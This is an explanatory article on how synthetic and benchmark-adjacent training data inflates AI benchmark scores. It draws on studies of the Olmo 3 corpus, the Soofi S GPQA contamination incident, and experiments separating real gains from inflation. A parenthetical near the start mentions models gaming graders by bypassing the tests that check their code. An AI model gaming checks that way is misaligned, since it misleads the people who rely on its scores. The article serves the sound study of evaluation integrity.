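# How synthetic training data inflates AI benchmark scores, and how much measured progress is real

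## What does it mean to game a benchmark with synthetic data?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores with their new releases, and many people outside the field treat rising scores as a measure of how fast AI is improving. Developers also now train their models on large amounts of synthetic data, which is written or transformed by a model or program rather than collected from people. Some of this data closely resembles the benchmarks, and training on it can raise a model's score while the ability the benchmark is meant to measure improves less, or not at all.

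The slang for this is "benchmaxxing": training towards benchmark scores in ways that do not improve the underlying ability. "Gaming" suggests intent, but a lot of the problem is probably accidental. Test questions drift into training data without anyone putting them there, and the score that results looks just like one that somebody rigged. (A model can also earn a false score by exploiting a flaw in the grading software, for instance by bypassing the tests that check its code, as the blog post *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes, but that is a different cause.)

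### What a score stands for

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. Its example is GSM8K, a popular set of short grade-school maths word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. The task is to answer the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the answer key. A benchmark has "construct validity" to the degree that its score supports claims about the phenomenon.

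Nobody needs a model to solve those particular problems, whose answers are already public. As Bean and colleagues point out, the items are effectively a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and the score is useful as an estimate of how the model would do on the rest. That estimate only works if the model has no special acquaintance with the sample. Suppose a model can solve a fraction $p$ of all problems of some kind, and has also memorised the answers to a random fraction $m$ of the test. Its expected score is

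$$m + (1-m)\,p$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $m = 0.2$ this comes to 0.68, eight points more than the model would score on new problems. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports an experiment of this type, in which small models (34 to 344 million parameters) were trained on text containing varying numbers of copies of the test set of MATH, another maths benchmark. Scores on MATH rose with the number of copies.

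The formula treats every test item as either memorised or new. Most of the trouble with synthetic data comes from the ground in between.

### How close training data can come to a test

Suppose that this problem, written in the style of GSM8K, is a test item:

> A baker makes 48 rolls. She sells three quarters of them in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. How many rolls does she have left?

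She sells 36 and then 6, so the answer is 6. The closest match is exact contamination, where the training data contains the problem word for word, perhaps because someone posted the benchmark on a web page that a crawler later collected.

A little further out are semantic duplicates, training items that pose the same problem in different words or supply its solution:

> A baker bakes 48 rolls and sells three-quarters of them before noon. After lunch, customers buy half of the rest. How many rolls are left at closing time?

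In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call training on such items soft contamination. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. A duplicate can therefore have a completely different story, such as a library lending out three quarters of its 48 tablets on Monday and half of the rest on Tuesday. It can also require more than the test item does, such as the baker's takings as well as her leftover rolls. A problem that stops after the morning's sales is not a duplicate, because it covers only part of the solution.

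Benchmark-adjacent data resembles the benchmark's items without containing or restating any of them:

> A farmer picks 60 pears. She gives a third of them to a neighbour and packs the rest equally into 8 boxes. How many pears are in each box?

This problem has a different solution but the same format: a tiny story about one person, small round numbers, a couple of steps and a single whole number as the answer. A model that trains on a hundred thousand such problems will pick up GSM8K's conventions along with the arithmetic. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues reserve the word "benchmaxxing" for training on synthetic data that is close to the benchmark but does not include the test set.

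Broad practice of the same skill is furthest away. A textbook chapter on fractions or a forum argument about how to split a restaurant bill can teach everything the baker problem requires while looking nothing like it. Such practice is hard to object to.

The lines between these distances are blurry, particularly in grade-school maths. Suppose the baker from the earlier example has 80 rolls and sells two fifths of them in a morning. On the functional definition, this new problem is arguably a duplicate, since whoever can solve it can solve the original. On a stricter reading, it is another problem of the same type. Short word problems have a limited number of solution structures, so a large enough set of benchmark-adjacent problems will contain many that match test items step for step. Thankaraj and colleagues use such rewrites in Factory-GSM, which keeps the solution structure of GSM8K problems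 but changes the surface context, to test whether a model's skill survives the change. If the same rewrites had appeared in training data, Spiesberger and colleagues would presumably have counted them as soft contamination.

### How developers make synthetic data, and where a test can leak in

One common method is rephrasing, in which a developer has a model rewrite web pages as, say, tutorials. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) includes an audit of whether this spreads test items, which searched the generated documents for any run of ten consecutive words shared with a benchmark. In the worst configuration, it flagged 0.057% of the documents. This low rate is reassuring about copied text, but much less so about reworded text. If a web page contains the baker problem, rephrasing turns an exact copy, which a word-matching filter would catch, into a semantic duplicate,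 which the filter will probably miss. Decontamination, the filtering of training data to remove overlap with tests, relies heavily on word matching. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried published decontamination methods on semantic duplicates from a real training corpus, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

Developers also generate variants of seed questions. There are many ways to do this, and *FLAMES*, by Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, compares ten strategies for synthetic maths data alone. Spiesberger and colleagues deliberately made semantic duplicates for their experiments. For ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, they used a short program to shuffle the clues, one language model to swap the categories (colours become shapes), and another to reword the text. This procedure works the same way wherever the seeds came from, so it can turn ordinary practice problems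 into more practice material. But if a few test items have slipped in among the seeds, which can easily happen when the seeds come from public collections, it produces semantic duplicates of those items in bulk.

A template is a pattern with gaps, and it can produce questions without a seed question. A program fills in a name, a number, an object and a fraction, then computes the answer. MuSR, a benchmark that includes murder mysteries, uses a more elaborate version in which the generator starts from a tree of facts about motive, means and opportunity, and a language model writes the story around it. Anyone who imitates a benchmark's generator can produce unlimited data that resembles the benchmark, and if the pattern has few gaps, some of it will match real test items by chance.

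The solutions can be synthetic too. Often a stronger "teacher" model writes out the reasoning for each problem and a weaker "student" model learns to imitate it. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write worked answers for Olmo 3, a model with openly published training data. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) showed in *Data Laundering* that a teacher trained on a test can pass on some of what it learned to a student that never sees the test, even when it teaches with a different dataset.

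In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires practice environments with answers that a program can check, and benchmarks consist largely of such tasks. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) that benchmarks are therefore immediately open to this kind of training, and that teams in the laboratories inevitably build environments that closely resemble them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said, partly from what he had heard from others, that companies have whole teams producing new environments, and that these teams want good numbers on release day and take inspiration from the evaluations, mostly without meaning to. Test questions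 can also enter the training data by accident. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data included verbatim copies of about half of the ZebraLogic test set, an error that its developers have since fixed.

Finally, a benchmark can influence training data even when none of its text is included. Developers test several data mixtures and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) names Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as models whose developers chose pretraining data this way. The paper counts this as a form of "training on the test task", its term for any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. Decontamination filters cannot detect the practice because it puts no benchmark text in the training data.

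### Four tests of genuine capability

Asking how widely a gain generalizes makes it easier to discuss whether the gain is "genuine." Four tests, each broader than the last, provide a working definition.

The narrowest test uses seen items, meaning items that had copies in the training data. For example, a model that trained on the baker problem is tested on that same problem and can pass from memory alone.

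Next come unseen items of the same benchmark. Researchers can obtain them by holding some test items out of training (these are "held-out" items, whether or not they are secret), or by writing a matched fresh set, new items that imitate the benchmark in style and difficulty. Comparing the two kinds of item puts a number on inflation, the part of a gain that does not carry over. Thankaraj and colleagues define an Inflation Score along these lines. Write $B$ for accuracy on the benchmark and $H$ for accuracy on a held-out set that demands the same capability, with the subscript $1$ for a model trained with the extra data and $0$ for one trained without it:

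$$\text{inflation} = (B_1 - H_1) - (B_0 - H_0)$$

Suppose, for example, that the extra data raises the benchmark score from 50 to 70 and the held-out score from 48 to 55. The gap grows from 2 points to 15, so 13 of the 20 points gained are inflation.

A model can pass this test and still have learned something narrow. If it has absorbed the conventions of GSM8K, it will do well on fresh problems that follow them, and the formula will give a result near zero. Detecting this requires a control benchmark, which is a different benchmark of the same skill. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" when it extends to unseen items of one benchmark but not to related benchmarks. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites a related case, in which extra multiple-choice training data raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by more than ten points but did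 not change scores on TriviaQA, a general question-answering benchmark.

Choosing a good control is difficult. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two criteria from psychological testing. Scores on two maths benchmarks should correlate with each other, and should do so more strongly than either correlates with scores on an unrelated subject such as history trivia. Otherwise the two benchmarks may only reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks. The control also must not be too hard for the model. Spiesberger and colleagues concede that Olmo 3 got 28% on their control for MuSR, where guessing would give about 24%, so the lack of improvement on the control is weak evidence that nothing carried over.

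The widest test is real work, such as handling the bakery's actual stock sheet, with two missing entries and an unexplained column. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

Writers disagree about which of these tests a model ought to pass. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and quite different from training on the test data. They object to the unfair comparison between models that have done different amounts of it, so they propose giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. Spiesberger and colleagues take seriously the objection to their own project that if developers can include every common task in the training data, it may matter little that gains do not generalize. They reply that anyone who holds this view should say so openly,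 because scores are usually interpreted on the assumption that training and test are separate. They add that a model trained on the known tasks may still be unable to handle unfamiliar ones.

Sutskever leans towards a stricter standard. He compares today's models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every technique, and he expects a gifted classmate with 100 hours of practice to have the better career. *AI in 2025*, an end-of-year essay, uses "benchmaxxing" to mean success on a small set of static examples rather than general ability. It treats apparent progress as an unknown mixture of benchmaxxing, hidden contamination, real improvement and other factors. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* goes furthest, proposing to replace benchmarks as evidence of usefulness with experiments that measure what happens when people use the models in their work.

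## How much benchmark-like material is already in training data?

Answering this requires a model whose training data outsiders can read, and few exist. Spiesberger and colleagues used one of them, Olmo 3, and searched its data for material that matches four benchmarks. MBPP has short Python tasks that an entry-level programmer can solve, CodeForces has problems from programming competitions, ZebraLogic has grid puzzles, and MuSR has murder mysteries.

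### Searching the Olmo 3 corpus

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, uses an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then uses much smaller datasets to teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Spiesberger and colleagues took a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, together around 260 GB of text. The post-training data includes about 2 million example prompts with answers, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

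That is far too much for anyone, or any AI judge, to compare with every test item. So the first stage of the search used embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector), in such a way that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ measures how well their directions agree:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

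It is 1 when the directions are identical and close to 0 when the texts have little to do with each other.

Two problems can be highly similar just because both are about bakers, so for MBPP and CodeForces the second stage used an AI judge to identify duplicates. For each test item, the researchers took the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets and picked either the closest 100 or a random 100 from each set. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judged whether each training text was a duplicate of the test item. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then reviewed the flagged pairs and checked whether the training text supplied the algorithm that the test item needs.

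The researchers checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It identified at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled as the same task, but where the test item was a special case of the training text, it missed 30.4% of pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

### What turned up

| Benchmark | Share of test items with a match | Type of match |
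|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 100% | semantic duplicates |
| CodeForces | 75.9% | semantic duplicates |
| ZebraLogic | at least 49.5% | exact copies |
| MuSR | none found | – |

The MBPP result is less serious than it sounds, because any large collection of code will contain similar tasks, whether or not the people who wrote the code had heard of MBPP. One test item asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate in the pretraining data is a one-line C function meant to do the same. The C function gives the wrong volume because C rounds 4/3 down to 1, but the judge was instructed to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions. Another item asks for a dictionary sorted by value, and the match is a snippet of Python with a comment in Chinese. Maths contests have a similar problem, since some of their questions appear online before the contest.

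For CodeForces, the amount of duplication depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted their 1,150 confirmed pairs by type. Only 15.3% were near-verbatim restatements, and another 9.9% were paraphrases in the same language. In 63.2%, the problem statements were different and only the algorithm was the same. Pairs of this last type were also the largest group for MBPP, at 42.9% of a sample of 1,200 pairs.

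An MBPP example shows how different the two texts can be. The test item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training text asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second. A programming course would teach this trick, so it's debatable whether training a model on it counts as contamination or legitimate learning. The 75.9% is therefore closer to the share of CodeForces problems for which the training data contains a worked precedent than to the share that have leaked.

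Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds. They searched only 1% of the pretraining data, considered only the top 0.1% of matches by similarity, and used a judge that misses some duplicates. Searching deeper also revealed more duplicates. The judge found one for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems when it checked the single closest match, but for 75.9% when it checked the closest 100.

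There is a complication, though, which is that false alarms also accumulate with depth. With 100 candidates from each of five datasets, a problem gets up to 500 chances to be flagged by mistake. Suppose that none of the candidates were duplicates and that the judge wrongly flagged just 3 in every 1,000. The share of problems with at least one match would still be

$$1 - 0.997^{500} \approx 0.78$$

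A check of 190 pairs can't rule out an error rate that small. The second pass with Gemini 3 Pro was meant to remove such errors and probably removed many, but the published error rates cover only the first judge. The MBPP figure looks reliable because about 90% of MBPP items already have a duplicate when the judge checks only the closest matches. The CodeForces figure is less certain, and the true number could be higher or lower.

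Duplicates are rare within the corpus even when nearly every test item has one. For MBPP, about 40% of the pairs sampled from the top 0.1% were duplicates, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples for any given test item. Spiesberger and colleagues use this as the "natural" rate in experiments that measure how training on duplicates affects scores. However, MBPP is unusually elementary, and they found only a few duplicates per problem for CodeForces.

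The verbatim ZebraLogic copies in the reinforcement-learning data are a simpler case. They covered at least 70% of the test items among the larger puzzles (grids of 4×4 and up). Olmo 3's published ZebraLogic scores roughly indicate the effect: 18% after the first stage of post-training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the last 4.5 points are probably due to training on test items. They found no copies in the second stage's data, so they attribute its larger gain of 10.4 points to better logical reasoning.

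The texts most similar to MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and a manual review found nothing resembling its mysteries. The search covered all of the post-training data but only a sample of the pretraining data.

### Why filters miss reworded items

The Olmo team had filtered its data against benchmarks before training, much as other developers do. The standard method is n-gram matching, which removes a training text if it shares a run of $n$ consecutive words (or tokens, the word fragments that models process) with a test item. A common choice is $n = 13$.

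The baker problem from the previous section has 29 words, so it contains $29 - 13 + 1 = 17$ different runs of thirteen words. A web page that quotes the problem contains all 17, and the filter catches it. The reworded version, in which the baker sells her rolls "before noon" and customers buy half of the rest "after lunch", contains none of them. Its longest overlap with the original is five words, "sells three quarters of them". A developer could make the filter stricter by looking for shorter runs, but then it would also match unrelated text. The four words "does she have left" must occur in thousands of other word problems. Translations are even harder to catch, since a German version might share nothing with the original except the number 48.

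The table breaks down Spiesberger and colleagues' test of published filters, giving the percentage of duplicate pairs that each one removed:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared run of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13-grams) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

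The pairs came from data that the Olmo team had already filtered, so the copies that are easiest to detect were probably gone before the test began. The same filters would presumably remove a much larger share of all contamination from raw web text. The test does show that a corpus can still contain a lot of reworded material after standard filtering, and that adding more filters of the same kind hardly helps.

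More sophisticated methods did no better at the settings tested. For MBPP, the researchers also tried a tool that detects copied code even when the variables have been renamed. It removed 0.21% of the pairs. An embedding model for code, set to remove anything with a similarity of at least 0.8, removed 0.20%. A threshold low enough to catch most duplicates would also remove a lot of text that merely covers a similar topic. In the main search, which used a different embedding model, 60–85% of the pairs above 0.8 were duplicates, but the rate fell steeply between 0.7 and 0.4.

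Spiesberger and colleagues suggest training a small model to recognise duplicates, and built two prototypes. On held-out pairs labelled by the AI judge, the one for MBPP found 89% of the duplicates and the one for CodeForces 84%, with few false alarms. Such a model could filter training data, at least for benchmarks its builders have in mind. But it's not obvious that developers should use it on MBPP, because removing every program that computes the volume of a sphere or sorts a dictionary would make the trained model worse at programming, even though the test would be cleaner.

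### The GPQA Diamond case

In July 2026, outsiders found reworded questions from the GPQA benchmark in the published training data of Soofi S, a new German–English language model from a publicly funded German consortium. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search, and its "Diamond" subset is one of the most widely quoted tests of language models. The developers give their account of what happened in a revised version of their technical report.

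The questions were in a dataset called QA-base. Many benchmarks have a training split for practice and a test split for scoring. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) say that they designed QA-base to contain paraphrased training splits of 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. They did this openly, and cite similar material in the training data of Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as precedents. So deliberate training on text derived from benchmarks is common enough for a developer to mention it in passing. The developers had not intended to include test questions.

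The developers attribute the error to a label. GPQA has no training split, and its creators published the whole test as a single file set, which carries the default label "train" on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most such datasets. The program that built QA-base selected material by label, so it took the entire test, paraphrased it and added a machine-translated German version. The same thing happened with three other benchmarks (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks), but the developers had not reported scores on any of them.

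Users who inspected the QA-base dataset said it contained paraphrased GPQA questions, including the Diamond subset, and Droste and colleagues confirmed this by checking their own pipeline. The description of QA-base as just a light rephrasing of GPQA Diamond is wrong, or at least incomplete, since GPQA was one ingredient among many. Another allegation was that the developers had trained on the dataset for ten epochs, or ten full passes. Droste and colleagues don't address this in their account of the incident, but they put QA-base at about 0.05% of the data for the final large phase of training, a share that already allows for repeated sources.

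There is also no evidence that the developers meant to cheat. The mislabelled split is a plausible explanation, and it accounts for the three benchmarks from which they had nothing to gain. Someone who wanted to hide test questions would also be unlikely to publish the dataset. But the developers acknowledge that it was their job to check that a split labelled "train" was really a training split.

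How much the contamination raised the score is much less clear. During the phase that included QA-base, Soofi S went from 32.3 to 43.4 on GPQA Diamond. The developers were tracking benchmark scores throughout and saw nothing odd, because the rise was gradual and other benchmarks were rising too. HumanEval, a coding test, gained 18.3 points, and the science and maths portion of MMLU gained 9.0. The developers now describe the GPQA curve as slow inflation that looks just like real improvement. That is probably a fair warning about such curves, but some of the 11.1-point gain may well be real. Separating the two would take a second training run without the GPQA questions, and the report doesn't include one.

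Droste and colleagues have withdrawn the GPQA scores, recalculated their averages without them for every model they compare, and released a corrected dataset. They now require each benchmark's training split to appear on a list drawn up from the original publications, which would have prevented this error. They will also screen their final training data for n-gram overlap with the tests, though this would probably have missed most of the paraphrased questions, and almost certainly the German ones.

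### What nobody outside can check

Outsiders can't do this kind of inspection for the best-known commercial models and have only the developers' short descriptions of their filtering. Spiesberger and colleagues compiled what nine model releases disclose, from GPT-3 in 2020 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The methods that developers specify all work by matching text. Anthropic used exact matches, shared substrings and 20-grams for Opus 4.5, DeepSeek used 10-grams for R1, and the Olmo team started from 13-grams. Only Google mentions semantic filtering, for Gemini 2.5, and it doesn't explain how this works. According to the same survey, developers of newer releases either say nothing about decontamination or refer readers to older documents. At least one 2026 release, Soofi S, does have a stated procedure, which also relies on n-grams.

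Developers may do more than they disclose. A company with a large budget could search its whole corpus with embeddings and AI judges, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues could afford to search only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. But there are reasons to expect more duplicates in closed corpora than in Olmo 3's. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that leading developers train on more text and that many now produce rephrasings on a large scale. The study's search also did not cover the most advanced reinforcement-learning environments. These points don't establish a duplicate rate for closed corpora, and it would be a mistake to apply the 75.9% for CodeForces to Claude or Gemini.

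Researchers can sometimes tell that a closed model has memorised a test item by questioning it directly, for instance by having it complete the text word for word. But these checks also depend on exact wording, so they will usually miss an item that appeared in the training data only as a paraphrase.

Researchers could find the ZebraLogic copies and the GPQA paraphrases because the developers had published their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues worry that such findings encourage developers to keep their data private to avoid similar embarrassment, and they ask readers not to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated.

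## How far can such data raise a score, and does the gain carry over?

An early experiment gives an idea of the upper limit. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained small open models on reworded versions of three test sets. A language model reworded each item, a filter compared the result with the original, and the rewording was repeated until the filter no longer found a shared run of words. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on the reworded items (for 16 passes, in the case of MMLU) and tested them on the originals. These are the scores for the models with 13 billion parameters:

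| Benchmark | Before | Trained on the reworded test | Trained on the test itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval, so a far smaller model had apparently beaten it by 14 points. The smaller model roughly matched GPT-4 on the other two benchmarks.

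Versions further from the original still raised scores, but by less. Training on MMLU questions and answer options translated into Chinese gave a score of 80.9. On HumanEval, training on solutions in C gave 48.2, and training on solutions in five languages other than Python gave 67.1, again matching GPT-4's score.

So enough soft contamination can inflate a score to almost any level. But Yang and colleagues tested their models on the same items they had reworded for training, and the models made 16 passes over the reworded versions, which would not happen by accident. Their experiment left open whether such a model also improves on items it hasn't trained on or on other tests of the same skill, and what a more plausible amount of this data would do. Later studies have examined those questions.

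### Items left out of the training data

Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks (MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP) in half. They finetuned Olmo 3 (trained the finished model a little further) on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, the "seen" items, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. Then they tested it on the original items of both halves and on a control benchmark. The controls were TrueDetective (hard detective puzzles) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

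The table gives accuracy in per cent. "None" is the model before finetuning, for which there is a single figure.

| Benchmark | Finetuning data | Seen items | Unseen items | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | same facts, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | some facts changed, new story | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | similar texts from the corpus | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
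| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | reworded, shuffled, new categories | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | similar texts from the corpus | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | similar texts from the corpus | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

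On MuSR, all the duplicates had about the same effect, and it was just as large on the unseen half, so memory of particular mysteries can't explain it. More likely, Olmo 3 learned a method from Claude's worked answers. Claude itself scores 91.6% on MuSR, and Olmo 3 reached 86–87% with Claude as its teacher. With a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, Olmo 3 reached only 81–83%.

The finetuning data contains duplicates of other mysteries but none of the unseen ones, so for the unseen half it is benchmark-adjacent data. The gain of about 20 points on that half therefore comes from practising MuSR-style mysteries with good worked answers. Brand-new mysteries from the same generator might have worked equally well, but the study didn't test this.

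Spiesberger and colleagues argue that duplication causes the gains and that similarity alone isn't enough. Their evidence is that finetuning on the items in Olmo 3's training data that were closest to the benchmark without being duplicates didn't help.

This comparison means little for MuSR, because the corpus search found nothing closely resembling its mysteries. It is fairer for MBPP, where the score on unseen items was 53.6 with duplicates and 48.8 with similar texts. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

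The flat control scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Olmo 3 does little better than guessing on TrueDetective. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so scores on it would probably stay flat even if a model became much better at logic grids. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend same-domain controls on which the model already scores well above chance. They also ran five more general benchmarks, mainly to check for damage, and all five scores stayed within three points of their starting values.

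On ZebraLogic, by contrast, rewording the puzzles gave no clear gain on either half, and combining all three changes lowered the score by more than eight points. The researchers tentatively suggest that the changes added up, so that both the puzzles and Claude's reasoning about them became too different from the test. Exact copies did help, including on unseen items (+6.5 points). But Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data already contained about half of ZebraLogic, so some "unseen" items were probably not new to the model, and finetuning may partly have restored what it had memorized earlier.

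MBPP is the only case in which the gain clearly extended beyond the benchmark. Exact copies helped mainly on the items the model had seen, raising scores by 16.6 points on those and 2.4 on unseen items, and they lowered the HumanEval score. Semantic duplicates raised scores by 8.7 points on seen items, 7.2 on unseen items and 11.7 on HumanEval. The HumanEval gain is only about twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, the duplicates were decent teaching material for Python, so at least some of the gain is probably real. Claude had written several different solutions to each task, with a comment above each line of code, and the researchers had checked that the solutions passed the tests.

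### A more realistic dose

In those runs, Olmo 3 was trained on half a benchmark at a time. Spiesberger and colleagues also tested what happens when duplicates make up a small part of an ordinary training set.

The researchers took the rate they had estimated for MBPP, 4 duplicates of a given test item per 10,000 training examples, and applied it to MuSR, which has no known duplicates in Olmo 3's data. They started with 10,000 ordinary instruction-and-answer examples. For the contaminated version, they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. A third version contained four exact copies of each of those 125 mysteries instead. None of the three versions included the other 125 mysteries.

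The researchers then trained three base models, which had only been pretrained, for ten passes (epochs) over each version. The next table shows their accuracy on MuSR after this training. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives about 50%.

| Model | Items | Before | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
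| | unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates added 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points on unseen items compared with clean data. All three differences are statistically significant, but the tests account only for variation between questions, not between repeated training runs.

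The result for Olmo 3 is the least reliable. After five of the ten epochs, the contaminated model was slightly behind the clean one on unseen items, at 56.5% against 57.4%. Over the next five epochs it gained 5.9 points, while the clean model lost 6.4 and fell back almost to guessing. So about half of the final gap comes from the clean model getting worse. Comparing the clean model at epoch 5 with the contaminated model at epoch 10 gives a gap of 5 points. With Alibaba's two Qwen models, by contrast, the clean runs kept improving, and the contaminated runs were significantly ahead by epoch 5.

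Olmo 3 again stayed near chance on the control, TrueDetective. The contaminated Qwen3 model improved modestly, so some of what it learned may have helped it with other mysteries.

The dose of 4 in 10,000 comes from MBPP, a benchmark of very common programming tasks, and it looks high even for those. If each of MBPP's 257 test tasks had duplicates at that rate, they would make up about 10% of the training data, unless many texts duplicated several tasks at once. An appendix to the same study reports tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP task in a search of roughly 350 million texts, which is a far lower rate unless it counts only duplicates among the texts the AI judge checked. Spiesberger and colleagues consider their estimate conservative. But for a benchmark as unusual as MuSR, a rate of 4 in 10,000 seems more likely to result from someone generating practice mysteries than from accident.

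The number of passes matters too. Over ten epochs, each seen mystery appeared 40 times in some form. The experiment is good evidence that a 5% share of benchmark-like material can raise a score by around ten points, but weaker evidence about what stray duplicates do in a corpus of trillions of words.

### Data that only resembles the benchmark

Thankaraj and colleagues studied training data that contains no test items, even reworded ones. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they compared training on benchmark-adjacent synthetic data with training directly on the test set, under controlled conditions and with models of several sizes. They report that the benchmark-adjacent data can inflate scores as much as the test set itself.

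Their measure is the Inflation Score introduced earlier, the amount by which the added data widens the gap between benchmark and held-out accuracy. The result depends heavily on the held-out set, as the MuSR experiments show. If the seen mysteries in the table above serve as the benchmark and the unseen ones as the held-out set, exact copies give an Inflation Score of 22.8 for Olmo 3, 32.2 for Qwen3 and 26.0 for Qwen3.5. Semantic duplicates give only 5.5, 3.3 and 3.9, because they raised accuracy on both sets by similar amounts. Unseen items from the same benchmark therefore work well for detecting memorised answers but are poor at showing when a model has learned patterns specific to the benchmark.

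Thankaraj and colleagues' held-out set presumably has to come from outside the benchmark, since training on benchmark-adjacent data leaves every benchmark item unseen. Their result may look so different from the failure of "similar texts" in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments because benchmark-adjacent data is made to match the benchmark, while those texts were just the closest ones available in an existing corpus.

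Factory-GSM, the rewrite of GSM8K that keeps each problem's solution structure but changes its surface context, is a more direct test. Models trained on benchmark-adjacent data did substantially worse on it than on GSM8K, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts tied to the look of GSM8K problems. If they had become better at multi-step arithmetic, changing the setting should have mattered much less. An unfamiliar setting can make a problem harder for any model, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary model's drop on the same rewrite.

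A filter that searches for test items can't find data like this, so Thankaraj and colleagues also tried to detect it through gradients. The gradient of a training example describes how the model's error on that example changes as each of its weights changes. Write $g_x$ for the gradient of a training example $x$ and $g_t$ for that of a test item $t$. A small training step on $x$, of size $\eta$, changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_x$, and so changes the error on $t$ by approximately

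$$-\eta \; g_x \cdot g_t$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $x$ reduces the model's error on $t$. Comparing gradients shows whether a particular model would learn similar things from two texts, while comparing embeddings only shows whether the texts are about similar things. The problems about the baker's rolls and the farmer's pears have different subjects, but training a model on one might well help it solve the other.

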